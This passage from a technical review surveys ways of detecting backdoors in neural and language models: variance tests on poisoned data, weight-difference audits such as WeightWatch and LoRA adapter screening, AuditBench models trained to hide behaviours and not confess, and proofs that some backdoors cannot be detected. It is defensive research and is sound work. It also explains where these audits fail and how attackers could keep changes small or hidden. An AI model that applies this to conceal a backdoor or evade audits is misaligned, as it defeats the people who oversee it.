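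That score uses plain distances, so a shift along a low-variance direction could also make it small. Two other results suggest that this did not happen. ResNet-20, the network in the main experiment, has only 64 numbers in each activation, few enough to whiten them all. SPECTRE should therefore have been able to detect a shift that was small in absolute terms but large relative to the clean data's standard deviation in that direction. And in VGG-16, a different image network, spectral signatures removed 59% and 53% of the adaptive poison, while SPECTRE removed none. If the poison had been in low-variance directions, SPECTRE should have done better than spectral signatures, which look for high-variance directions. The comparison is imperfect because spectral signatures discard images from every class, so they cannot fail by picking the wrong class, as SPECTRE can.

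SPECTRE can also fail against non-adaptive attacks. On a dataset of German road signs, it removed none of the poison from three of the four such attacks that Qi and colleagues tried. Spectral signatures removed at least 71% of the poison in all four cases, but also discarded 18–25% of the clean images. The road-sign classes vary greatly in size, and a method tuned on ten classes of equal size may not work as well on them.

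A proper experiment on the low-variance idea would keep the length of the shift fixed, vary the clean variance along its direction, and run both kinds of test on the result.

### When training never stops

Tran and colleagues could miss 57 poisoned images without much harm because they trained the final network only once. Many developers keep training on new data, and Wang and colleagues found that continued training undermines filters that catch most of the poison. In their federated experiments, a server repeatedly updated a model with contributions from a changing set of clients, 3% of them malicious. They tried eight existing defences, including SPECTRE, on a model that reads handwritten characters. Each defence slowed the backdoor, SPECTRE the most, but over 12,000 rounds the attack success rate approached 100% with every one of them.

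In backdoor leakage, a little poison gets past the filter in each round, and the model keeps learning from it. A filter that removes 99% of the poison therefore only delays the backdoor.

Stopping training early helps only if the model learns its intended task before it learns the backdoor. With 3% malicious clients, the model reached 99% accuracy while the attack success rate was still at most 1%. With 25% malicious clients, the model learned the backdoor first.

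Wang and colleagues combined the two ideas in a method called shadow learning, which uses a filter to reduce the share of malicious clients and then stops before the rest can do their work. In the simplest version, the server knows which label the attacker is aiming for:

1. The server trains a main model on every client's data, without any defence, and accepts that it will contain the backdoor.
2. Once the main model has settled, the server uses its activations to fit a SPECTRE filter, which excludes suspicious clients.
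3. It trains a second model, the shadow model, from scratch on the remaining clients and stops as soon as accuracy levels off.
4. When an input arrives, the main model classifies it. If the answer is the label that the attacker is aiming for, the server discards that answer and uses the shadow model's instead.
5. When the data for that label change noticeably, the server starts a new shadow model.

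The main model can keep learning indefinitely, because nobody relies on it for the one label where the backdoor matters. With 3% malicious clients, the attack success rate was 0.13% on handwritten characters and 0.92% on CIFAR-10. With larger shares, shadow learning stayed well ahead of SPECTRE used alone:

| Malicious clients | Characters, SPECTRE alone | Characters, shadow learning | CIFAR-10, SPECTRE alone | CIFAR-10, shadow learning |
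|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 99.0% | 0.7% | 75.8% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 99.3% | 1.0% | 88.3% | 3.6% |
| 35% | 100% | 3.1% | 89.3% | 9.7% |
| 45% | 100% | 5.0% | 90.9% | 18.7% |

The server does not need to know the attacker's label exactly. When Wang and colleagues gave it a list of up to nine of the ten possible labels, it identified the right one every time. With no information about the label, its performance fell only gradually.

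The method needs sufficiently detailed activations. In these experiments, each client sent the average activation of its examples with the suspect label. A more private version, in which each client sent one average over all its examples, worked when every client had a similar mix of data. When clients had the characters of different writers, honest clients differed so much from one another that the malicious ones no longer stood out, much as a high-variance direction hides a shift. The attack success rate then rose to between 57% and 74%. Filtering individual examples instead brought it back to between 1% and 5%, but was somewhat less private.

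### Code and language models

The training examples of a text-generating model have no small set of labels that would let an auditor check them one class at a time. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, therefore had to pool all their training examples, which lowers the share of poisoned examples in the sample and probably raises the variance of the clean ones. In CIFAR-10, for comparison, 250 images are about 5% of one class but only 0.5% of the whole training set.

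The models read the body of a function and predicted its name. The triggers were short pieces of code that never run, either identical each time or generated at random. When the attacker wanted one fixed name, poisoning 1% of the data made the models predict that name for 94% to 99.9% of functions containing a trigger.

The top direction alone was often not enough to find the poison, so Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi scored each example by its distance from the mean within the top ten directions. They reason that a piece of code is a more complex trigger than a coloured pixel and leaves traces in more directions. Using ten directions instead of one removed much more poison in several cases, but using more than ten did not always help.

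The choice of activations mattered at least as much, and the activations that exposed most of the poison in one model missed most of it in another. In a model that reads code as a sequence of words and symbols, the final state of the part that reads the input exposed 99.6% of the poison in one experiment with 1% poisoning, while the vectors from its attention mechanism exposed none. In a model that reads code as a syntax tree, with 5% poisoning, the attention vectors exposed 96.9% of the poison and the averaged output of the part that reads the input exposed 17.6%.

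Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, revisited the question using newer models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, which write short descriptions of Python functions. The backdoor made the models describe a function as safely loaded from the disk. The researchers combined three kinds of trigger with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and without a defence the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time in every combination. They then tried 28 settings of the spectral test on each combination.

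In five of the nine cases, another setting gave a lower attack success rate after retraining than the usual setting of ten directions, by 50 percentage points on average. (Le and colleagues count six cases, but in one of them the rate was zero with both settings.) With 5% of the data poisoned by randomly generated code, the rate was 100% under the usual setting and 4.3% under the best one. With 10% poisoned in the same way, the rate was 99% even under the best of the 28 settings.

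The number of directions mattered most clearly when poison was rare. At a poisoning rate of 1%, settings with ten or more directions left an average attack success rate of 10.8%, compared with 97.8% for settings with three or fewer. This fits the mixture formula, because rarer poison adds less variance and so its direction ranks lower. At 5% and 10%, settings with fewer directions did slightly better, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

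An auditor would have to choose a setting without knowing how much of the data is poisoned. Le and colleagues suggest checking the model's score on test data from the same source, since those data would be poisoned too. At a poisoning rate of 10%, this score rose from 17.7 to about 26, so heavy poisoning might be detectable this way. At 1%, it stayed between 17.4 and 19.5.

They also found that the share of poison removed, which most researchers report, poorly predicts whether the backdoor survives. Its rank correlation with the defence's success was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that is clean. The second measure is useful for comparing methods in the laboratory, but an auditor cannot compute either one without knowing which examples are poisoned.

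The most recent model in the study was Qwen2.5-Coder, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for programming. Le and colleagues poisoned 1% of its training data. Using 50 directions instead of the usual ten lowered the attack success rate after retraining from 25% to 12.5% for triggers adapted to each piece of code, and from 100% to 50% for randomly generated triggers. For a fixed trigger, the rate stayed at 100%, although less than 0.1% of the remaining training data was poisoned. All these rates are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that they come from very few test cases.

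These results come from the unwhitened version of the test, run on models far smaller than today's leading ones. SPECTRE might do better on the same data if non-Gaussian activations do not distort its estimates.

Larger training sets could make poisoning harder to detect from variance. Le and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the number of examples needed to poison a language model is nearly constant, whatever the size of the training set. Suppose an attacker plants 250 examples and the training set grows from 50,000 examples to 50 million. If the shift stays the same, the variance it adds falls a thousandfold. The extra data also reduce the random scatter in the measured variances, but the detection threshold moves only about 32 times closer to the clean level, according to Nadakuditi and Silverstein's formula.

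## Inspecting the weights themselves

An auditor who has the original checkpoint does not need the poisoned data, because the difference between the original and modified weights contains whatever the modification added, including a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

### Splitting a weight difference into directions

Consider a layer that multiplies an activation a by a weight matrix. If a modification adds ΔW to that matrix, the layer's output changes by ΔWa. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the weight difference as a sum of simple terms:

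ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how far the activation extends along an input direction v, multiplies that by its singular value σ, and adds the result to the output along a direction u. The directions have length one, and the singular values run from largest to smallest. A matrix with only one term has rank one, and its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) equals σ.

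Auditors use the SVD because a narrow new behaviour may need only a few terms. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) give the simplest case in *Watch the Weights*. If gradient descent trains one layer repeatedly on a single input a, every update is some output vector times aᵀ, so the total change has rank one however long the training lasts. Evans and Tanner (2026) proved in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* that the smallest change to a layer that alters the network's output for k inputs, and preserves it for the others in a given set, has rank at most k. A backdoor that treats all triggered inputs alike could therefore stand out from the many weaker changes that ordinary fine-tuning makes.

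### Low variance is not a small singular value

The SVD of a weight difference ranks directions by how strongly the modification acts along them, while PCA ranks them by variance. The direction with the least variance can therefore rank first in the SVD.

The term σuvᵀ produces a response with standard deviation σs, where s is the standard deviation of the activations along v. In the running example, s is 10 along the top direction and 0.5 along the low-variance one. An always-on change that must produce a response of size 1 on ordinary inputs therefore needs a norm of 1/10 = 0.1 along the top direction, but 1/0.5 = 2 along the low-variance one. Moving the change to the low-variance direction, where a top-variance test will miss it, makes it 20 times larger in the weight difference.

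A triggered change does not need a large norm. If the trigger moves the activation 10 units along the low-variance direction, a norm of 0.1 is enough to produce a response of 1, while ordinary inputs produce a response of only 0.05.

| Change | Input direction | Movement along it | Norm needed for a response of 1 | Response to ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on | Top | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
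| Always-on | Low-variance | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Triggered | Top | 10, from the trigger | 0.1 | 1 |
| Triggered | Low-variance | 10, from the trigger | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A backdoor along the top direction would work poorly, because ordinary inputs would activate it about as strongly as the trigger does. A backdoor along the low-variance direction requires only a small weight difference and has almost no effect on clean inputs. But each use of the trigger moves the activation by 20 standard deviations, which a whitened test would catch.

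The trigger case assumes a 10-unit shift, which the original network may already produce in response to a rare string. If it doesn't, the attacker must also change earlier layers, and those changes appear in the weight difference too. The figure of 2 for an always-on change assumes that texts on the affected subject vary no more along the low-variance direction than other texts do. If they lie far out along it, the subject itself works like a trigger and the norm can be smaller.

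Evans and Tanner provide the general formula. Let R be a matrix with one column for each input's activation at the layer, and let D contain the change that each input needs in the layer's output. The smallest weight difference that achieves this is

ΔW* = DR⁺,

where R⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that also exists for matrices that are not square. For a single input with activation a and required change d, the norm is ‖d‖/‖a‖. For many inputs, the pseudoinverse divides by the singular values of R, which for centred activations are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal components. That division is where the factor of 20 comes from.

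The formula covers changes to one layer and assumes that the layers after it are locally invertible. Evans and Tanner also proved that spreading a change over more layers never increases the smallest total norm. When they retrained a ten-layer linear network to relabel one training point, the norm fell as they allowed more layers to change. An auditor who inspects each layer separately may therefore have even less to detect in each one.

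### Monitoring the directions that changed most

The singular vectors of a weight difference are only lists of numbers, and an auditor still has to work out what they do. Zhong and Raghunathan use ordinary conversations for this. Their method, WeightWatch, monitors a fine-tuned language model whose original is available:

1. In each layer, subtract the original weights from the modified ones for two matrices: those through which the attention mechanism and the feed-forward block add their results to the model's activations.
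2. Apply the SVD to each difference and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) with any token's activation.
4. Flag a later input if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

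The most extreme inputs so far set the range, so false alarms become rarer as more inputs are processed. The nth ordinary input sets a new high or low along a given direction with probability 2/n. With t directions, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n.

The recorded range has much the same effect as whitening, since it is narrow where ordinary activations vary little. The relevant variance is along u, the direction in which the change adds its response. For 50,000 Gaussian inputs, the range would extend about 4.2 standard deviations each way, which is 2.1 units for a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 42 units for one with a standard deviation of 10. A backdoor that adds 10 units would leave the first range but stay well inside the second. These figures are a rough guide, because WeightWatch measures angles instead of distances.

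Inspecting the weights can reveal a hidden change that a variance test misses. In one case study, Zhong and Raghunathan took a model that refused harmful requests unless they contained a secret string, and computed the principal components of its activations. The components separated triggered prompts from 626 clean ones when the sample included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10. A direction taken from the weight difference separated the two groups cleanly. It ranked twelfth by singular value in its matrix, so an auditor who kept only the top few directions would have missed it.

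The main experiments used 50,000 conversations, two thirds of them from records of real chatbot use. The backdoors made models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

| Training method | Trigger | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | One word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| Adapter | Three words together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
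| Adapter | Any of three words | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Adapter | A phrase (two models) | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| All weights | One word | 82.1% | 98.6% | 0.97% |
| All weights | Two words together | 37.5% | 56.4% | 1.04% |
| All weights | Either of two words | 46.9% | 72.6% | 1.04% |
| Poisoned human feedback | A secret string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low rate for "any of three words" to the fact that two of the words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary conversations. This explains only part of the problem. When they repeated the experiment with rarer words, the method flagged 52.5% of prompts before the reply, but the figure at the end of the reply rose only to 69.7%.

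Results were also erratic when fine-tuning had changed all the weights. The averages in the table include checkpoints saved before the backdoor had taken hold. The later checkpoints alone average 72% for two words together and 80% for either of two words, but individual checkpoints range from 17% to 100%. Checkpoints from the same training run could differ by more than 50 percentage points, so one successful test is weak evidence about the next model.

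On the five models trained with poisoned feedback, WeightWatch flagged 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts. A simpler comparison, which measures how much the original and modified models' activations differ, caught 11.5% to 97.4% at a false positive rate of 2%. BEAT, which needs only the model's replies, caught at most 17%. Its designers had measured false alarms on short, simple prompts, but this traffic included attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, which BEAT does not easily distinguish from triggers.

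For unlearned models, WeightWatch had to flag questions about the removed subject. It flagged 91.0% of them in a model trained to forget Harry Potter, with 1.8% false positives, and 95.4% in a model trained to avoid harmful content, with 0.9% false positives. In Zephyr-RMU, a model that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it flagged only 36.2%, with 0.7% false positives. None of the three unlearning methods chooses its directions by activation variance, so these results do not show how WeightWatch would perform on the low-variance changes of Xiao and colleagues.

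The directions the method flagged did affect behaviour. Suppressing them in Zephyr-RMU raised its score on hazardous biology questions from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before unlearning. However, this required a looser setting that flagged 8.5% of ordinary inputs. The Harry Potter model still gave false answers about the books after the same treatment.

Zhong and Raghunathan also ran the method on three released models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and read the conversations that set the extremes of the ranges. All three models processed the same conversations, so differences between them probably reflect their fine-tuning. Requests for prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, made up 1.6% of the extreme conversations for OLMo, 1.0% for Qwen and 0.5% for Llama. Marketing was a prominent topic for OLMo and Llama, and solving equations was prominent for Llama. Zhong and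 Raghunathan traced OLMo's image prompts and marketing to a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations in its public training data.

They also report a focus on Chinese ideology in Qwen, but the keyword evidence is thin. The Chinese word for "socialism" appeared in 15 of Qwen's extreme conversations, compared with 11 for OLMo and 10 for Llama. The exercise could not have ruled out a backdoor in any of the three models, because WeightWatch reacts to a trigger only when someone uses it.

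### Screening adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training two thin matrices, B and A. Their product BA is the weight difference, so anyone who downloads a LoRA adapter already has that difference. Public repositories hold thousands of adapters, too many to test each one by chatting with the model.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, built a detector that never runs the model. They trained 500 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, 400 clean and 100 poisoned, and added up the weight differences of the four attention matrices in one late layer. They computed five numbers from the sum: the largest singular value, the norm, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of the singular values (how evenly they are spread) and the kurtosis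 of the weights (how much a few extreme entries dominate). A logistic regression then classified each adapter using a weighted sum of the five numbers. Kurtosis and the largest singular value's share had most of the influence on the classification.

On 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters, the detector was 97% accurate, missing two backdoors and raising one false alarm. The reported false positive rate of under 2% is based on that one false alarm, and with only 50 clean adapters, the true rate could be as high as 10%. Even at a 2% rate, in a repository of 10,000 adapters with ten backdoors, the detector would raise about 200 false alarms while finding nine or ten backdoors.

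In a later version, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured each attention matrix separately and classified all 100 test adapters correctly in each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They also compared the strongest singular direction with the model's vocabulary. Words from the attacker's intended output usually appeared among the direction's top 20 matches when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but almost never at 1%. Calibration requires labelled adapters from each model family, because the families differ more from each other than clean adapters do from poisoned ones.

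An even simpler measure can work on a small scale. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the norm of BA alone, adjusted for matrix size, perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters in a group of 34.

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) object that researchers usually train and test such detectors on the same kinds of attack, while a real auditor does not know which attack to expect. They scored detectors on PADBench, a public library of 13,300 adapters, using AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored adapter gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. When they trained the original five-number detector on three attacks and tested it on a fourth, its AUROC averaged 0.47, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

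New attacks explain only part of this failure. On three of the four attacks, the five-number detector scored only 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 even when Pitzalis and colleagues had trained it on that same attack. They used a different base model, and PADBench supplies only two of the four attention matrices that the detector was designed to add up. The five numbers from one layer may not transfer to a new setting. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test the later version of the detector, which treats the matrices separately.

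The paper's detector, Z-PEFT, computes similar statistics for every attention head (one of the parallel units that make up the attention mechanism) in every layer. It averaged 0.94 on attacks not seen in training. PEFTGuard, an older detector that works on the raw weights, averaged 0.84, though its training was stopped after 24 hours. In a harder test that mixed datasets, adapter types and sizes, Z-PEFT scored 0.64 on one unfamiliar attack. It scored 0.26 on AdaLoRA, an adapter type absent from its training, which means it ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. On familiar settings it scored 0.999.

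These detectors mostly ignore the direction of a weight change. Replacing v with any other unit vector leaves the singular values of σuvᵀ unchanged, so an attacker gains nothing by moving a change of the same norm into a low-variance direction. An always-on change would have to be larger there to keep its effect, which should make it easier to detect, but a triggered change could stay small.

### Running the strongest term alone

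The SVD can also help an auditor question a model about itself. Researchers tried this on AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to employees of the AI company Anthropic. The models' makers had also trained them not to confess. In one adapter that the researchers examined closely, one term dominated most of the weight differences. They suspected that this term held the hidden behaviour and that weaker terms held the training against confession.

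They therefore kept only the strongest term of each weight difference, added it to the original model, and asked the resulting model 15 questions prompting it to disclose any unusual behaviour. A second language model read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if at least one guess was right. The success rate was 85–98% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18–38% for models that had learned it from example conversations.

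The suspicion that different terms have different roles is unproven. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that a model that has only practised a behaviour may be unable to describe it, whichever terms the auditor keeps. Even before the training against confession, models trained on documents admitted to the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for those trained on conversations.

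AuditBench also suits the method because each of its models has one hidden behaviour. In a brief trial on a different model, trained to exploit 52 biases in how its answers were graded, the strongest term alone revealed none. The two strongest terms revealed three biases, and so did the three strongest.

### Attackers who try to avoid detection

None of these audits was tested against an attacker trying to defeat it. The AuditBench models resist questioning but were not trained to resist an SVD. Zhong and Raghunathan say WeightWatch is not robust to attackers who know about it. They note that such an attacker could disrupt the comparison with the original model, though this would leave a suspiciously large weight difference. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who does not adapt, and expect a backdoor spread over more singular directions to be less effective. Pitzalis and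 colleagues leave attackers who imitate clean adapters to future work.

Evidence on the size of weight changes suggests this gap matters. Evans and Tanner trained one layer at a time of a small five-layer network until it misclassified a chosen input, then compared the weight changes with the theoretical minimum. With a light penalty on size, the changes were 1.3 to 3.9 times larger than necessary. With a penalty 100 times heavier, training still succeeded in two of the five layers, where the changes were within 7% of the minimum. Backdoors in current benchmarks may be easy to spot partly because nobody tried to make them small. An attacker could make smaller changes without the cryptographic methods used to make weight changes provably hidden.

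The closest thing to a test of an adaptive attacker comes from face recognition. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) showed that simple changes to a system's weights could make it fail only on people the attacker had chosen, with nothing added to their photographs. The study measured whether the attack worked, but not whether an auditor could find it.

Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025), in *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, found that several leading pretrained systems represent faces almost entirely within a limited set of directions, with very little variance in the rest. This variance structure made the manipulation by Zehavi and colleagues less effective. However, Bowditch and colleagues also proposed a way for the attacker to overcome the problem. They call the structure a weak defence, and an auditor cannot count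 on attackers ignoring it.

### Without the original checkpoint

An auditor who has only the modified weights can still apply the SVD to them directly. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried this, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

Suppose the original matrix in the running example was 768 by 768 and filled with random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its largest singular value would be about 1.1. An added change of norm 2 would stand out above that, but one of norm 0.1 would be lost among the hundreds of existing singular values. Trained matrices also have some large singular values that come from ordinary training, so even the larger change might not look unusual.

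The adapter detectors need the original weights only if someone has merged the adapter into the model. Running the strongest term alone always requires the original weights, because the auditor has to add the term back to them. The variance structure that Bowditch and colleagues describe can be measured on the modified model without the original, but measuring it is not a test for tampering.

The small singular values of the full weights are also worth inspecting. Evans and Tanner built image classifiers with a dormant backdoor that becomes active when the owner compresses the model by discarding the smallest singular values of its final layer. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 10.1% before compression, about chance for ten classes. Discarding the two smallest of the ten singular values raised it to 96.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 85.9% to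 85.1%. The directions that looked least important had been keeping the backdoor inactive. The backdoor was less well hidden in Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, where the attack succeeded 45.5% of the time before compression and 86.0% afterwards.

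## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

An attacker who knows which test an auditor will run can try to defeat it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that Zehavi and colleagues showed how their face-recognition attack could get past tests on the rank and singular values of the changed weights. But an auditor can respond with a new test. Cryptographers have therefore tried to prove that every test of a certain kind must fail, including tests that nobody has invented yet.

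### What counts as undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the definitions that later work builds on. In its setting, a client asks a company to train a classifier with a specified algorithm. The company either does so honestly or runs another procedure that produces a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly alter any input to change the classifier's answer.

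An auditor receives one classifier, without knowing which procedure produced it, and either flags or passes it. The auditor's advantage is the probability of flagging a backdoored classifier minus the probability of flagging an honest one. A test that flags 90% of backdoored classifiers and 5% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.85, and a coin toss has an advantage of zero. The backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every permitted test shrinks towards zero as the models grow.

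The permitted tests depend partly on the auditor's access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor has all the weights and, in the results of Goldwasser and colleagues, the training data too.

Undetectability also depends on computing power. Computational undetectability covers only efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Statistical undetectability covers all tests, however long they take. The largest advantage any test can have equals the total variation distance between the two distributions of models, so a proof of statistical undetectability has to show that this distance is small.

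The tests of variance and weights in the earlier sections are all efficient, so a proof that a backdoor is computationally undetectable with white-box access implies that none of them can detect it when the auditor has only the model and clean data. The proof does not cover an auditor who also has triggered inputs, because the definition does not give the auditor the key needed to make them.

### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

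Their first theorem shows that a trainer can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient auditor with black-box access can detect the change. It assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Even someone with the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree, and seeing some triggered inputs does not help them make new ones.

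However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from anyone who reads the weights. An auditor with the original checkpoint could subtract its weights from the modified model's and see that somebody had added something.

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box theorems are stronger but cover much simpler models, with a single hidden layer. In one model, called random Fourier features, this layer computes cosines of random combinations of the inputs. In the other, it uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Both models have random hidden weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. They proved that a trainer who tampers only with the random numbers can add a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to the weights and training data. The proof for cosines assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of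 points in many dimensions) are hard, and the proof for ReLU assumes that a problem called sparse PCA is hard.

They name spectral signatures and SPECTRE among the methods that must fail. But they think backdoors made by poisoning data are probably detectable, because spectral signatures have worked against them.

The result also affects attempts to certify that a classifier is robust, meaning that no small alteration of an input changes its answer. If someone could undetectably backdoor an algorithm that always produced robust classifiers, the backdoored classifier would look exactly like a robust one, but a small alteration could change its answer on any input.

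### Sparse PCA: a covariance test that is hard to run

Sparse PCA is a covariance test by definition. An auditor has n samples in d dimensions, all from the same Gaussian distribution. Its covariance is either the identity matrix I, which means a variance of 1 in every direction, or

I + θvvᵀ,

where v is an unknown vector of length one with only k nonzero entries. In the second case the variance along v is 1 + θ, and the auditor has to decide which case applies. In the backdoors that rely on this problem, each sample is the list of weights leading into one neuron. The auditor therefore can't collect more samples, as one could with activations.

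How large θ has to be depends on the method. These thresholds leave out constant factors:

| Method | Smallest detectable θ | With d = n = 10,000 and k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | √(d/n) | 1 |
| Checking each coordinate separately | k√(log d / n) | 0.6 |
| Checking every set of k coordinates | √(k log d / n) | 0.14 |

The first threshold is the limit that Nadakuditi and Silverstein found for an auditor who knows the clean covariance exactly. The second comes from measuring the variance of each coordinate separately. If the k nonzero entries of v are equally large, each of those coordinates has variance 1 + θ/k. The auditor can detect them once θ/k exceeds the largest chance deviation among d coordinates, which is about √(log d / n).

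The third threshold is the information limit, below which the samples contain too little evidence for any method to work. Reaching it means trying every set of k coordinates, and here there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ sets. No known efficient method works far below the first two thresholds. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) assume that no efficient method exists when θ is well below k√(log d / n) and k is at most about √d. Their evidence is a link to the planted clique problem, the task of telling a random network of points from one where somebody has connected every member of a small group to every other.

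In this example, the missing constants raise the threshold for checking single coordinates to about 1.2, which is no better than the threshold for ordinary PCA. Checking single coordinates clearly beats PCA only when v has fewer nonzero entries or d is larger.

Suppose θ is 0.5. Someone who knew v could project the 10,000 samples onto it and measure a variance of about 1.5, compared with 1 for a model without the backdoor. Sampling error would be only one or two hundredths, so the backdoor would be obvious.

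An auditor who does not know v has a much harder task. With as many dimensions as samples, the largest measured variance is about 4 even if every true variance is 1, so ordinary PCA finds nothing unusual. Each of the 20 affected coordinates has a variance of 1.025, and nearly 400 of the other coordinates have higher measured variances by chance.

The planted direction stays hidden because an auditor doesn't know which direction to check, and there are too many to try. Low variance doesn't hide it, since it has more variance than the other directions. Whitening doesn't help find it, because the covariance without the backdoor is already the identity matrix.

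### A secret direction with ordinary variance

The proof for random Fourier features uses a different problem, continuous learning with errors. The samples again look Gaussian, except along one secret direction, where they gather in thin, evenly spaced bands. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the density along the secret direction. The variance computed from it is almost exactly 1, the same as in every other direction, so the covariance matrix is practically the same with and without the backdoor. A variance test would fail even if the auditor knew the secret direction, whereas in sparse PCA that knowledge makes the test succeed immediately. The auditor would have to draw a histogram along the direction to see the bands.

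Detecting the bands without knowing the direction is at least as hard as finding unusually short vectors in lattices, a problem whose difficulty much of post-quantum cryptography relies on. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that a broad class of algorithms that use the data only through averages would need an impractical amount of computation to solve closely related problems.

Collins and colleagues built this backdoor with two standard Python libraries, showing that it does not need specialist cryptographic tools. On a task with 64 input numbers and 1,200 features, the backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and one without the backdoor was 68.4% accurate. The real key changed 86.9% of the backdoored model's answers, and more than 99% after the researchers corrected one setting. A random fake key changed about 49%, roughly the rate expected by chance.

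The researchers found no sign of the backdoor in the weights. The weights passed two tests for whether they looked Gaussian, and no eigenvalue of their covariance fell outside the range expected from noise. If the variance along the secret direction is 1, the covariance test was bound to find nothing. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, the researchers ran them on two honest models and again found no difference. This check can reveal false alarms, but it cannot show whether the tests would miss a real backdoor.

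The models were also tiny, taking at most 128 numbers as input. Collins and colleagues warn that no one has shown that the underlying problem is hard at that size. Their experiment shows that the backdoor works and that some common tests miss it, but the claim that all efficient tests miss it depends on the proof.

Triggered inputs might not help an auditor who looks only at the hidden layer. The key reverses the sign of every feature, so an input with activation a has an activation close to −a once triggered. The clean and triggered groups have the same covariance, and their means differ by −2μ_c, where μ_c is the clean mean. If the features average close to zero on clean inputs, as they do when the inputs vary widely enough, then by the mixture formula the triggered inputs add almost no variance. Top-variance and whitened tests would both fail at that layer, even with half the inputs triggered.

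The inputs are a better place to look. The key adds the same vector to every triggered input, so anyone who sees one of them next to its original can copy the trigger. An auditor with logs of past inputs could search them for a repeated shift. Collins and colleagues mention this risk for the attacker but do not test it.

### Backdoors that no amount of computing can find

The results so far leave open whether an auditor with unlimited computing power could succeed. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that for one family of deep networks even this auditor would fail. The networks must meet three conditions:

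- The first layer is a random Gaussian matrix that compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number m, and training never changes it.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs by very much. They can otherwise be of any kind, and training can change them.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

For every efficient way of training such networks, there is a dishonest version whose models are within a total variation distance of about √(m/n) of the honest ones, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, where the first layer compresses n numbers into m. If it compresses a million numbers into a thousand, the distance is about 0.03 by this estimate, so a test that flags 5% of honest models would flag roughly 8% of backdoored ones at best. If it compresses a small picture of 784 pixels into 28 numbers, the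 estimate rises to 0.19, and the guarantee is much weaker.

The proof that the backdoor is undetectable needs no unproved assumption. The proof is possible because every honest network of this kind contains pairs of different inputs that produce almost the same output. Finding such a pair is infeasible if learning with errors, a standard lattice problem, is as hard as Bogdanov and colleagues assume. The dishonest trainer has a secret that can be used to find, for any input, another input that produces almost the same output.

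This gives the owner a narrower power than the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues do. The owner can make the network treat two different inputs as nearly identical, which could cause false matches or missed detections in a security system, but cannot choose the network's answer or change it by slightly altering an input. In a small demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network to place similar pictures of clothing close together. It placed an altered picture of an ankle boot much closer to the original than it placed a picture of a different ankle boot.

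They also see a legitimate use for the secret. A trainer could reveal it to prove who made a model, and anyone could check the claim by running the model on two inputs.

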